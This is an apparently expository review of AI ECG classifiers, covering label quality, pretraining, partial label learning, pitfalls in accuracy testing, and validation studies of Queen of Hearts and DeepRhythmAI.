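A signed report does not always reflect a physician's independent reading. If a physician accepts a wrong automated report during an over-read, the error becomes a label, and the next network trained on that label learns the error from what looks like expert opinion.

Testing a network on reports from the same source as its training labels hides the errors in those labels. In the Swedish study of 988 automated reports of fibrillation or flutter, 89 reports were wrong and physicians left 36 of them uncorrected. Suppose a new network copied the old software exactly. If physicians had changed only wrong reports, the copy would match 935 of the 988 signed reports (94.6%), although only 899 of its answers (91.0%) were right. A perfect network would match 952 (96.4%), because its correct answers would be marked wrong on the 36 uncorrected reports. The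 test would therefore show a gap of less than two percentage points between the networks, when the true gap is nine.

Galanty and colleagues tested a publicly released network trained on machine-generated rhythm labels. On the expert-labelled Amsterdam segments, it detected 96.5% of atrial fibrillation, but only 36% of its alarms were correct. After they retrained the underlying network on two public collections with physician-reviewed labels, it detected 77%, and 87% of its alarms were correct. The better labels may explain part of the improvement, but the retrained network also had fewer categories to learn and new thresholds.

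Comparing the software's diagnosis with the physician's can expose some errors. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* describes how the makers of the first large Brazilian dataset compared the two and handled disagreements separately. Agreement is reassuring only if the physician had not already seen the software's diagnosis.

A fresh reading of each ECG is safer than relying on a confirmed automated diagnosis. In *Deep learning based ECG segmentation for delineation of diverse arrhythmias*, the labels began as automated diagnoses that an over-reader had confirmed. Two cardiologists then reviewed each one independently, and the researchers kept only the 1,557 ECGs on which they agreed. This removed disputed cases, from which a network might have learned the most.

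### Quantity and quality

Abreu and colleagues measured how many labels a network needs by training it on samples of 1,000 to 1,050,000 patients and testing it on the same 8,475 ECGs. Performance rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and more slowly after that. A network trained on 15,000 patients ranked an ECG with a given diagnosis above one without it 95.1% of the time, averaged over the 66 diagnoses. Training on the full collection raised this to 97.8%.

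The gain was much larger on average precision, which rose from 0.410 to 0.561. This measure summarises positive predictive value over all thresholds and depends more on false alarms. A sample of 15,000 patients may contain only a few dozen examples of a rare diagnosis, so the extra data matter most for rare diagnoses. Even with the full collection, average precision was 0.950 for atrial fibrillation but only 0.074 for isorhythmic atrioventricular dissociation, a rare condition in which the atria and ventricles beat separately at almost the same rate.

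Abreu and colleagues also argue that label quality may matter more than the size of the training set. When they fine-tuned their network on German and Chinese ECGs, it outperformed one that had been trained on 9.1 million ECGs, more than three times as many as theirs. But the networks also differed in design, training method and the range of diagnoses they had learned. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same ECGs twice, once with careful labels and once with rough ones.

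### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining lets a network do some of its learning before it needs expert labels. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues pretrained a network on 1.9 million ECGs without using their labels. They cut each ECG into two segments, hid some of the leads and trained the network to match the hidden parts with their context. They also trained it to give similar internal descriptions to segments from the same patient and different ones to segments from different patients. They then fine-tuned the network by replacing its final layer and training the whole network on labelled examples.

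They compared it with a network trained directly on about a million labelled ECGs. With all the labels, the two performed almost equally on the 77 diagnoses, and they remained equal when the researchers cut the labelled data to 10%, or about 100,000 ECGs. At 1%, or about 10,000, the pretrained network ranked ECGs correctly nine percentage points more often. By this measure, a team that could afford the 100,000 labels in the cost example would have gained nothing from pretraining on these common diagnoses, while a team with a tenth of that budget would have gained a lot.

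The pretrained network also did better on a rare disease. The researchers had only 334 ECGs for training networks to distinguish two genetic types of long QT syndrome. The pretrained network ranked pairs correctly 93.1% of the time, against 85.0% for the other. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set held just 127 ECGs, and some of the gap may be due to the pretrained network being 60 times larger. The smaller network had also had earlier training, on the 77 diagnoses from routine reports. Networks with no earlier training reached only 60.2%, so rough labels for common conditions can help with a rare one.

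Rough labels can also go into the fine-tuning stage. Galanty and colleagues fine-tuned one network on the two public collections alone and another on the same collections plus segments labelled by nurses. They used 70% of the 8,500 nurse-labelled segments for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They scored both networks with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. The extra segments raised the score for atrial fibrillation from 0.743 to 0.829 when nurses' labels served as the reference standard, but only from 0.814 to 0.830 when the expert panel's labels did. The smaller increase was no larger than the variation between training runs.

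Much of the apparent gain therefore depended on who labelled the test segments. The second network may have learned the nurses' labelling habits. It may also have learned the traces of particular patients, since the nurse-labelled training and test segments came from the same pool of 119 people, while the expert panel's segments came from other patients.

### Choosing and cleaning the labels

Active learning reserves experts' time for the recordings whose labels are likely to improve the classifier most. A team trains a first classifier on a small labelled set and runs it on the unlabelled recordings. Experts then label the recordings that it classifies with low confidence or that resemble known examples of a rare condition. The team retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

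*Accelerating Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes such a search through 1.6 million hours of ECG from more than 9,000 children in intensive care. The target was junctional arrhythmia, a rhythm that starts near the atrioventricular node and can follow heart surgery. Existing hospital records and bedside observations first yielded 154.9 hours of labelled ECG, but this approach took a lot of clinicians' time and covered too few patients. Searching for similar traces worked better, and 60.2% of the segments it proposed as junctional arrhythmia were correct. The final set contained 189.2 hours from 1,447 children. The search reduced the time needed to find each example, but that does not show that the resulting classifier is more accurate.

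A search of this kind can miss unusual forms of a condition because it looks for traces like those already found. The risk is greater when a classifier alone selects what experts see. For *CACHET-CADB*, a collection of ambulatory recordings, a network marked the start and end of each suspected episode of atrial fibrillation, and two cardiologists labelled only the marked segments. They could reject false alarms, but, as in SAFER, nobody reviewed what the software did not flag, so episodes the network missed went unlabelled.

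Label cleaning means looking for doubtful labels among existing ones. Kontou and colleagues built a tool that displays ECG segments as points on a map, with similar segments close together. An expert can spot a segment labelled as flutter in a cluster of fibrillation, check the trace and correct the label. This works for isolated mistakes, but if software has mislabelled a whole group of similar traces in the same way, none of them stands out on the map.

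Galanty and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole datasets. They trained a network separately on each of four public collections and checked how well it predicted labels it had not seen. F1 for atrial fibrillation was 0.92 to 0.94 in three of the collections and 0.76 in the fourth, from Georgia. F1 for sinus rhythm was 0.65 in one of the first three, from China. They kept the two collections with high scores for both rhythms. They point out that a network can also score highly by learning consistent machine errors, and that a low score may reflect harder patients instead of worse labels.

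Dangeti, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification*, automated the selection. During training, their method sets aside ECGs that the network already classifies confidently. For the rest, it calculates which parts of the trace most influenced the answer. It keeps ECGs where that influence is concentrated in a few places, and treats those where it is spread out as unreliable, dropping them until the final round. Across three public datasets, this improved the average F1 over all diagnoses and reduced computation. The dropped ECGs were mostly normal ones, which have no single abnormal spot to point to, so the method may be removing easy ECGs more than mislabelled ones.

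### Keeping every proposed diagnosis

All of these methods end with one answer for each ECG. Partial label learning keeps every diagnosis that the readers proposed and assumes that the right one is among them. Suppose one reader diagnoses atrial fibrillation and another sinus tachycardia, a fast but normal rhythm. The network currently gives these a probability of 0.5 and 0.3, with 0.2 left for everything else. The simplest method, known as DNPL, adds up the probability on the proposed diagnoses and calculates the error as

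−log(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.22

Training reduces this error by moving probability from the other diagnoses to the two candidates, without choosing between them. A second method, PRODEN, gradually favours one candidate. It gives fibrillation a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and tachycardia 0.375, trains the network with those weights, then recalculates them. As the network learns from clearer ECGs, the weight should shift towards one candidate.

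Rahmani, Hashemi and Etemad (2025), in *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning*, compared nine such methods with ordinary training on the same ambiguous labels. For real disagreement, they used the 827 Brazilian test ECGs, which six people had read. The readers disagreed on 12.6% of these. Rahmani and colleagues also created artificial ambiguity by adding false diagnoses to half the training ECGs in two public collections. Some of the additions were random, while others followed a pattern, such as diagnoses that call for similar treatment. The F1 scores below show four of the nine methods, with the artificial tests taken from a German collection:

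| Training method | Random false labels | False labels with similar treatment | Real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.432 | 0.520 | 0.709 |
| DNPL | 0.621 | 0.677 | 0.779 |
| PRODEN | 0.638 | 0.747 | 0.756 |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.534 | 0.730 | 0.593 |
| COMIC | 0.532 | 0.754 | 0.523 |

The gains on artificial errors carried over to real disagreement for the two simplest methods but reversed for the two more elaborate ones. COMIC, which corrects labels and gives extra weight to rare diagnoses, was the best of the nine when the false labels followed treatment patterns and the worst on real disagreement. Success on artificial errors therefore does not reliably predict which method will work on real ones. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that real disagreement is less regular than disagreement generated by any rule. It was also concentrated in certain diagnoses,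 and the methods helped least where readers disagreed most.

Dataset size is another possible explanation. The German collection has 21,837 ECGs, while the real test left about 660 for training and 165 for testing. Only 13 of the 827 ECGs showed atrial fibrillation, and most of the methods detected it no better than chance. DNPL's lead of 0.070 was also smaller than the spread across the three runs of ordinary training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to add artificial errors to a set as small as the Brazilian one, or collect several independent readings for a much larger set.

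Only three of the six readers in the Brazilian data were cardiology experts. The others were two residents and a medical student, so some of the conflicting labels were probably beginners' mistakes. A developer would normally resolve such conflicts by a vote or by asking a senior reader, but Rahmani and colleagues did not compare their methods with training on labels settled that way. They also used one expert's answer as the truth and made sure it was always among the candidate labels. In practice, every reader may miss the diagnosis, and then it will not be among the candidates even if all their answers are kept.

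## Accuracy tests on stored recordings

The most common way to test a finished classifier is to run it on ECGs from a hospital archive and count how often its answers match a reference standard. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk, because doctors treated the patients long ago. But no clinician acted on the software's answers, so the test measures how often they were right but cannot show whether they would have changed anyone's care.

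### Conditions for a fair test

No patient should have recordings in both the training and test data. One person's ECGs look alike from year to year, so a network may do well on a second recording because it has already learned that person's trace. To prevent this, Herman, Meyers and colleagues kept all of each patient's hospital visits in the same set when they developed Queen of Hearts, a network for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction on a 12-lead ECG (*International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion*, 2023).

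Testing on new patients from the same hospital is still fairly easy, because the ECG machines, population and diagnostic habits are the same. External validation uses patients from elsewhere. Among patients held back from its European data, Queen of Hearts ranked a patient with a blocked artery above a patient without one 94.6% of the time, compared with 90.3% among 633 patients from two American hospitals. An external result may not hold at other hospitals either. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*, a neural network for diagnosing heart attacks, trained on Korean patients, ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time in one European group and 84% in another.

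Researchers should also fix the threshold before they see the test results. If they try many thresholds on the test patients and report the best one, part of its measured accuracy is luck. Herman, Meyers and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.11 on a separate set of recordings, and later versions of the software use 0.5. Choosing a threshold on the test patients is especially risky when there are few of them. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* gives a specificity of 90% at a strict setting and 80% at a looser one, but only 20 patients in that comparison had no blockage, so the difference is two patients.

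The recordings should come from consecutive patients, meaning everyone who met the entry criteria over a set period. If researchers instead pick healthy volunteers and patients with obvious heart attacks, they leave out the cases in between, where most mistakes happen.

Finally, whoever decides the true diagnosis should not see the software's answer. Even then, the definition of the disease can greatly change the result. Cardiologists grade the blood flow through a coronary artery from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). Herman, Meyers and colleagues counted an occlusion if the flow was 0 or 1, or if it was higher but the patient needed urgent treatment to reopen the artery. By that definition, 78.0% of the network's alarms were right. If only a flow of 0 or 1 had counted, 48.5% of them would have been right. The broader definition makes sense because a clot can partly dissolve before angiography, but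 it makes the reference standard depend on the doctors' decision to treat urgently, which they may have based partly on the ECG.

### Queen of Hearts among emergency activations

When staff suspect a major heart attack, they can activate the catheterisation laboratory, calling in a team to find the blockage by angiography and reopen the artery. Herman, Mumma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations*, ran Queen of Hearts on the first ECGs of 1,032 patients for whom staff had done this at three American centres. Angiography and blood tests confirmed a heart attack in 601 of them. The network flagged 553 of these (92.0%), while standard triage had recognised 427 (71.0%).

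Triage missed the other 174 on the first ECG, but staff eventually activated the laboratory for them. Patients whose heart attacks triage missed entirely are absent from the study. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 304 activations in Houston. They warn in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* that such data cannot show the sensitivity of routine care. The network's 92% likewise applies only to heart attacks that somebody recognised, and the missing patients probably had less obvious ECGs.

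Herman, Mumma and colleagues report false positive rates of 7.9% for the network and 41.8% for standard triage, and their abstract gives these as 34 and 180 of the 431 patients without a confirmed heart attack. CRTonline (2025) repeated those counts. But flagging 34 of 431 would mean a specificity of 92.1%, not the reported 81.0%. At 81.0%, the network must have flagged about 82 of the 431, which is 7.9% of all 1,032 activations. The 41.8% likewise matches 431 out of 1,032, and it is a coincidence that 180 out of 431 gives the same percentage.

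The published 95% confidence interval for the 7.9% is also consistent with a sample of 1,032 rather than 431. It runs from 6.4% to 9.6%, whereas a sample of 431 would give roughly 5% to 11%.

The denominator is therefore almost certainly all activations, including those for real heart attacks. The false positive rate is usually the share of people without the condition who test positive, and by that measure the network's rate was 19%.

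The improvement may also be smaller than reported. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes a fivefold reduction in false alarms, from 41.8% to 7.9%, but this compares everyone who eventually set off an activation with those the network flagged on the first ECG. Standard triage had a reported specificity of 29.0%, which suggests that it cleared about 125 of the 431 patients on the first ECG. If so, the fair comparison is 306 false alarms against 82, a little under a fourfold reduction.

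If staff had cancelled every activation that the network rejected, they would have avoided about 349 unnecessary ones but also called off emergency treatment for 48 people with real heart attacks. In Houston, they would have avoided 86 unnecessary activations and called off treatment for 20 people with real heart attacks. The Houston figures are not independent confirmation, because the Houston hospital was one of the three American centres and the study periods overlap.

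*Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026) tested the network on 2,523 activations in the American Midwest. Sensitivity was 93.8% and specificity 79.7%, but specificity was measured on only 133 patients. Another 314 had raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but no narrowed artery to explain it. Sharkey and colleagues excluded these patients from the accuracy figures because no known ECG sign reliably separates them from patients with a blockage. The network flagged 193 of them, and counting those as false alarms would lower the specificity to 51% and the positive predictive value from 98.6% to 90%.

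Some of the 314 patients had inflammation of the heart muscle and its lining, and the network flagged 67% of that group. In a separate test of patients with inflammatory heart disease, Powerful Medical's *Specificity of the Occlusion Myocardial Infarction–Trained PMcardio Queen of Hearts AI-ECG* (2026) reports a specificity of 97.7% for inflammation mainly of the lining and 87.7% when the muscle was more involved. The Midwest patients had all looked ill enough to trigger an emergency activation, which may explain much of the difference.

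### Queen of Hearts among all patients with chest pain

*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) tested the network on a much broader group of 24,511 consecutive patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 (1.9%) had an occlusion myocardial infarction. The network found 243 of them and missed 224, a sensitivity of 52%. It also wrongly flagged 237 other patients, which gave it a specificity of 99% and a positive predictive value of 51%.

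Nearly half of the Swedish alarms were false, compared with about 13% in the three American centres. Yet the network wrongly flagged only 1% of the Swedish patients without a blockage, against 19% of the American patients without a heart attack. False alarms made up a larger share in Sweden because there were 51 patients without a blockage for every patient with one. If blockages had been as common as heart attacks were among the American activations, about 99% of alarms would have been correct at the Swedish sensitivity and specificity. If specificity in Sweden had been 81%, as in the American centres, there would have been almost 4,600 false alarms instead of 237.

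The Swedish results also show how much the choice of patients affects sensitivity. They can be split by whether the ECG met the usual STEMI criteria:

| Swedish patients | Blockages found | False alarms among those without a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Met STEMI criteria | 100 of 107 (93%) | 49 of 504 (10%) |
| Did not meet them | 143 of 360 (40%) | 188 of 23,540 (0.8%) |
| All | 243 of 467 (52%) | 237 of 24,044 (1%) |

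Among patients whose ECGs already looked like a major heart attack, the network did about as well as in the American studies. It found fewer than half of the blockages that the criteria missed, although patients with these blockages stand to gain most from a new test. The Swedish results may understate the network's overall sensitivity, because the study did not include patients with an obvious STEMI, whom ambulance crews took straight to the laboratory or the coronary care unit.

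Even so, the network outperformed the alternatives. The STEMI criteria found 107 blockages with 504 false alarms, while the network found more than twice as many blockages with fewer than half the false alarms. An older ECG program had a sensitivity of 32% and a positive predictive value of 26%. However, software applied the STEMI criteria using automatic measurements, so this was not a comparison with Swedish doctors. Many of the network's false alarms were also medically important, because 133 of the 237 patients involved were having a heart attack without a full blockage.

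With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the network would have found 57 more blockages but still missed 167 patients, and it would have raised 581 more false alarms.

Lindow and colleagues met most of the conditions for a fair test. They settled the diagnoses before anyone ran the network, and the company ran it without seeing the diagnoses. Reviewers looked at the ECG only for 22 heart attack patients who had died within three days without angiography. The main weakness is that only about a tenth of the 24,511 patients had angiography. For the rest, the researchers relied on troponin and medical registers, so they may have overlooked some blockages.

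Of the patients with a blockage whom the network flagged, only 21 had angiography within 90 minutes of the ECG. An alarm might have sped up treatment for the others, but doctors may have had reasons to wait that the ECG did not show. Testing whether an alarm speeds up treatment requires randomised trials such as DIFOCCULT-3.

### Independent tests and company authors

A Portuguese hospital tested the network on 812 patients admitted with a heart attack between 2020 and 2024, of whom 679 had an occlusion. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (Alves, Viana and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 58.9% and a specificity of 85.7%. The researchers selected patients by final diagnosis rather than emergency activation, so the group could include people whom triage had missed. This may be one reason for the lower sensitivity. Another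 may be the definition of an occlusion, which 84% of the Portuguese heart attacks met, while Lindow and colleagues would expect about half to meet it.

| Test | Patients | Had the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Authors with company ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, Mumma and colleagues | 1,032 activations | 58% | 92% | 81% | 87% | Yes |
| Cooper and colleagues | 304 activations | 61% | 89% | 73% | 84% | None listed |
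| Sharkey and colleagues | 2,209 activations | 94% | 94% | 80% | 99% | Yes |
| Alves and colleagues | 812 heart attacks | 84% | 59% | 86% | 95% | None listed |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24,511 with chest pain | 1.9% | 52% | 99% | 51% | Yes |

Robert Herman co-founded Powerful Medical, the company that makes Queen of Hearts, and is its chief medical officer. Pendell Meyers and Stephen Smith, who co-wrote several of the papers, consult for the company and hold stock options. *AI-Powered ECG Interpretation Found Better than Standard ECG in Acute MI* (Aggarwal, 2025) reports that the company supported the study of 1,032 activations. In Houston and Sweden, the company ran the software without knowing the diagnoses.

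Company ties do not explain the pattern in the table, though they could affect which patients researchers study and which results they emphasise. The study with the lowest sensitivity has three company shareholders among its authors. The three highest sensitivities come from patients who had already set off an alarm.

An Italian study tested AI on patients as they arrived instead of on stored recordings. Nani, Donazzan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*, enrolled 1,490 people with suspected heart attacks but no raised ST segments, and used a commercial smartphone product that they do not name. The product raised 108 alarms, of which 17 were false, and missed 27 occlusions. It therefore identified 77% of the occlusions (91 of 118). They conclude that it identified 84%, but that is the share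 of alarms that were correct (91 of 108). The 77% is well above the 40% that Queen of Hearts identified among the Swedish patients who did not meet STEMI criteria, although the product, the patients and the definition of an occlusion may all have differed.

### Test sets without difficult recordings

A test can also overstate software's accuracy by leaving out the recordings that are hardest to read. *Deep learning based ECG segmentation for delineation of diverse arrhythmias* used 525 test recordings from the same selected collection as its training data, so the test contained no disputed ECGs and none too noisy to interpret. The software marks where each wave begins and ends and does not make a full diagnosis, but the same selection would raise a diagnostic program's scores too.

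Suppose a program is right on 96% of clear recordings and 70% of noisy or disputed ones, and a fifth of a clinic's recordings are noisy or disputed. In every 100 recordings, it will make about three mistakes on the clear ones and six on the others, so it will be right about 91% of the time. If researchers remove the noisy and disputed recordings from the test, the program will score 96%, and the test will leave out about two-thirds of its mistakes.

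Researchers can exclude a large share of the recordings they collect. In *Cardiologist-level interpretable knowledge-fused deep neural network for automatic arrhythmia diagnosis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) started with 352,725 ECGs from a Shanghai hospital. They removed 29,315 for poor signal quality and 94,322 because they showed rhythm faults the network was not learning, which together made up 35% of the collection. A clinic that used the network would still receive such recordings, and the network would have no category for many of the faults in them.

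A test set can also contain too few examples of a difficult condition for poor results on them to affect the average. The wave-marking study found that networks with excellent scores on two standard public collections did much worse on fast rhythms, which are rare in those collections. The researchers found this weakness only when they scored each rhythm separately.

### Comparisons with cardiologists

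Jin and colleagues gave 1,261 of the selected recordings to three cardiologists, who labelled them independently. The cardiologists matched the reference labels 84.3% of the time on average, and the network matched them 93.7% of the time. The reference labels also came from cardiologists, because there is no outside test such as angiography for these rhythms.

The source of the reference labels therefore matters. Experienced cardiologists from the hospital had labelled the full collection, including the 40,000 recordings used to train the network. If their labels were also the reference standard, the network had a chance to learn those cardiologists' labelling habits, while the three readers relied on their own. If the reference standard was instead a vote among the three readers, they had the advantage, because each reader's vote helped set the standard.

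A calculation shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose a recording either shows a condition or does not, and every cardiologist is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. One cardiologist's labels are the reference standard. A second cardiologist will score 82%, matching those labels when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). A network that reproduces the first cardiologist's labels 95% of the time will score 95%. If its deviations from those labels are random, it is right on 86% of recordings (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). The network beats the second cardiologist by 13 points in the test, although the cardiologist is more accurate.

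Scores also differed between diagnoses, which the average does not show. The Shanghai network's F1 was 0.94 for sinus tachycardia and 0.56 for premature atrial beats, extra beats that start in the upper chambers. Jin and colleagues had added a step that uses medical rules to correct diagnoses of fast and slow sinus rhythms, and the network's biggest gains over six simpler networks were in sinus rhythms. Two of the simpler networks scored higher for atrial fibrillation. Some of the Shanghai network's lead over the cardiologists may also come from measuring the heart rate exactly near a cut-off, which rule-based programs have long been able to do.

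Angiography avoids this problem for blocked arteries. Herman, Meyers and colleagues compared Queen of Hearts with two experts. The network had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 93.7%, while the experts had 73.0% and 95.7%. The network found more blockages but raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy was almost identical, at 90.9% for the network and 90.8% for the experts. The two experts, Meyers and Smith, had also labelled some of the training ECGs, so the network had partly learned from the people it was tested against.

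In the Portuguese comparison, the cardiologists and the network performed about equally. The cardiologists found 406 of the 679 occlusions and raised 13 false alarms, while the network found 400 and raised 19. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Such comparisons may underrate clinicians who are not given information they would have at the bedside. Meyers and Smith read the ECGs without knowing the patients' symptoms or test results. An average can also hide differences between readers as large as those Pipilas and colleagues found, so a network could beat the group's average and still be less accurate than the cardiologist who would review its reports.

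## A test of AI in place of technicians on 14,606 long recordings

Long ambulatory recordings usually go first to ECG technicians, who search them and pass selected episodes to a physician. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could take over the technicians' job. The study, DRAI MARTINI, ran the Polish company Medicalgorithmics' DeepRhythmAI software on 14,606 recordings that technicians had already analysed. The recordings averaged 14 days each and totalled 211,010 days.

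Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings* explains that the researchers wanted to know what would happen if physicians received the software's findings with no technician in between. They did not set out to show that the software matched cardiologists.

### The technicians' work

The patients were Americans whose doctors had ordered monitoring between 2016 and 2019, most often for palpitations, fainting, dizziness or suspected atrial fibrillation. One of 167 certified technicians analysed each recording with an older program that compared heartbeat shapes with templates. The technician checked every event the program had marked, looked through the whole recording, and inspected the moments when the patient had reported symptoms and when the heart rate was fastest and slowest. The technician then chose episodes for the physician's report.

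Some services already give technicians a narrower job. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a trial of remote screening, a neural network proposed findings and technicians at iRhythm reviewed them. DRAI MARTINI tested removing the technicians altogether, so that the physician is the only person who sees any of the recording, and sees only the parts the software selects.

### How DeepRhythmAI reads a recording

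One network finds the QRS complexes and marks stretches that are too noisy to read. Six more then classify each heartbeat. Three of them use a long stretch of signal, including the trend in heart rate, and three use fine detail in a short window. The program averages their outputs and converts the sequence of beats into rhythms.

A loose electrode can produce a flat line that looks like asystole, so the developers trained another network on 11,670 strips with asystole or a long pause and 20,292 with noise or electrode faults. This network's output replaces the average whenever the gap between two beats exceeds two seconds.

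Medicalgorithmics pretrained the main networks on 1,716,141 five-minute strips, about 16 years of signal. It then fine-tuned them on 60,549 strips of up to 30 seconds, at most three weeks of signal. The strips came from 69,706 recordings, none of which appeared in the test.

### Strips and panels

The recordings contained 211,010 days of ECG, too much for a panel of experts to read, so Johnson and colleagues had a program select 34-second strips instead. For each type of rhythm, the program searched recordings in random order for places where DeepRhythmAI, the technician or both had marked that rhythm. It took at most one strip per patient from each of the two sets of markings. It stopped at 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less urgent one, or when the recordings ran out. The researchers used the number of recordings searched to convert the results into rates per 1,000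 patients.

This produced 5,235 usable strips containing about 49 hours of signal. Of these strips, 2,236 were marked as critical arrhythmias. Seventeen panels of three physicians, mostly cardiologists, labelled every heartbeat, first individually and then by consensus. Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues put the total effort at more than 1,500 hours in their blog post *Artificial Intelligence for Direct-To-Physician Reporting of Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (2025).

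The panels did not know who had marked a strip or why the program had chosen it, and strips of normal rhythm and noise were mixed in. They saw markers where DeepRhythmAI had located the QRS complexes, but not how it had classified the beats, and they could move or add markers. Seeing the markers probably had little effect, because the older program had located 98% of the complexes in the same places in strips where technicians missed an arrhythmia.

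A miss meant that one method detected no episodes of an arrhythmia in the whole recording while the other detected at least one. The reason given in the blog post for this definition is that a patient with seven episodes gets the same diagnosis if the software finds only five.

### Results by rhythm

DeepRhythmAI had a sensitivity of 98.6% for critical arrhythmias, against 80.3% for the technicians. It missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed 44.3. It also raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 days of recording against 5. That is roughly one false alarm for every six recordings, compared with one for every 14.

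The results differ widely between rhythms, which the averages don't show. Each cell of the table gives Johnson and colleagues' figure for DeepRhythmAI first, then their figure for the technicians. Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles.

| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value | False alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
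| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% / 90.5% | 1.1 / 12.0 | 82.3% / 88.9% | 27 / 14 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% / 62.9% | 1.6 / 20.6 | 70.6% / 65.8% | 24 / 18 |
| Asystole, 3.5 seconds or more | 100% / 80.6% | 0 / 5.6 | 65.7% / 91.2% | 15 / 2 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% / 64.4% | 0.1 / 2.5 | 27.2% / 67.7% | 18 / 2 |
| Third-degree heart block | 96.4% / 52.6% | 0.3 / 3.8 | 51.2% / 76.3% | 7 / 1 |

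Nearly half of the technicians' misses were supraventricular tachycardias, which are usually less dangerous than ventricular tachycardia or third-degree heart block. DeepRhythmAI's advantage was clearest for these arrhythmias, where it found about 23 more cases per 1,000 patients than the technicians did, with only six more false alarms.

The trade-off was much worse for ventricular tachycardia. Per 1,000 patients, DeepRhythmAI found 6.6 true cases and the technicians found 4.6, but DeepRhythmAI also raised about 15 more false alarms. A missed ventricular tachycardia can be fatal, so a physician may well accept the extra false alarms.

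Some of the errors were confusions between two critical arrhythmias, such as calling atrial fibrillation a supraventricular tachycardia. A physician would still have seen those episodes. Excluding these confusions reduces the misses to 2.3 per 1,000 patients for DeepRhythmAI and 39.4 for the technicians. Johnson and colleagues therefore report two ratios. Technicians missed 14 times as many diagnoses as the AI when the confusions are counted, and 17 times as many when they are not.

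### Better software or fewer people

DRAI MARTINI compared DeepRhythmAI working alone with technicians using older software. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the technicians might have done better or worse with a different program. The study did not test technicians using DeepRhythmAI, who might have kept most of its extra diagnoses and removed many of its false alarms before a physician saw them.

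An earlier study suggests that much of the gain came from the software. *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks* (Fiorina et al., 2022) used 1,000 day-long recordings from three hospitals. Electrophysiologists, who specialise in heart rhythm, had read the recordings with conventional software, and cardiologists then read them with another company's network. Sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 98% with the network and 91% without it. The gap was almost the same as in DRAI MARTINI, although specialists read the recordings both times.

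Johnson and colleagues also point to fatigue and information overload, because the technicians did worse relative to DeepRhythmAI as recordings grew longer. They missed 7.8 times as many diagnoses as DeepRhythmAI in recordings of one or two days and 17.9 times as many in those of eight days or more. The first figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 19.8. Even if the trend is real, fatigue from long recordings cannot explain the large gap in recordings of one or two days.

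The technicians had one advantage, since they knew the patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, and DeepRhythmAI did not.

Medicalgorithmics supplied the recorder, the software, the data curation and the statistical analyses. It also paid consulting fees to Linda Johnson, who led the study and sat on one of the panels. The paper states that Johnson designed the study independently before receiving those fees, but its list of contributions also credits two company employees and one former employee with the design. No company employees sat on the steering committee, and blinding the panels limited the room for bias in judging the strips. The software's code is proprietary, so other researchers cannot examine it. They may request the data, but only to check the published results.

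### Arrhythmias that both methods missed

The program took its arrhythmia strips only from places that DeepRhythmAI or a technician had marked. The sensitivity calculation left out any patient's arrhythmia that both had missed, so the reported sensitivities are upper estimates.

Johnson and colleagues reply that shared misses would lower both sensitivities without changing which was higher. They are right, because each shared miss adds one to both totals of missed arrhythmias. But whether AI-only analysis is safe depends on how many arrhythmias the software misses, as well as on whether technicians miss more.

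The results allow a rough estimate. Technicians found about 80% of the arrhythmias that DeepRhythmAI found. If they also found 80% of those it missed, the 3.2 known misses per 1,000 patients would be four-fifths of a true total of 4.0, and 0.8 would have escaped both. The total rises quickly if the technicians were worse at finding the arrhythmias that DeepRhythmAI missed:

| Share of DeepRhythmAI's misses that technicians found | Missed by both, per 1,000 patients | All DeepRhythmAI misses | All technician misses | Ratio |
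|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3.2 | 44.3 | 14 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 4.0 | 45.1 | 11 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 6.4 | 47.5 | 7 |
| 25% | 9.6 | 12.8 | 53.9 | 4 |

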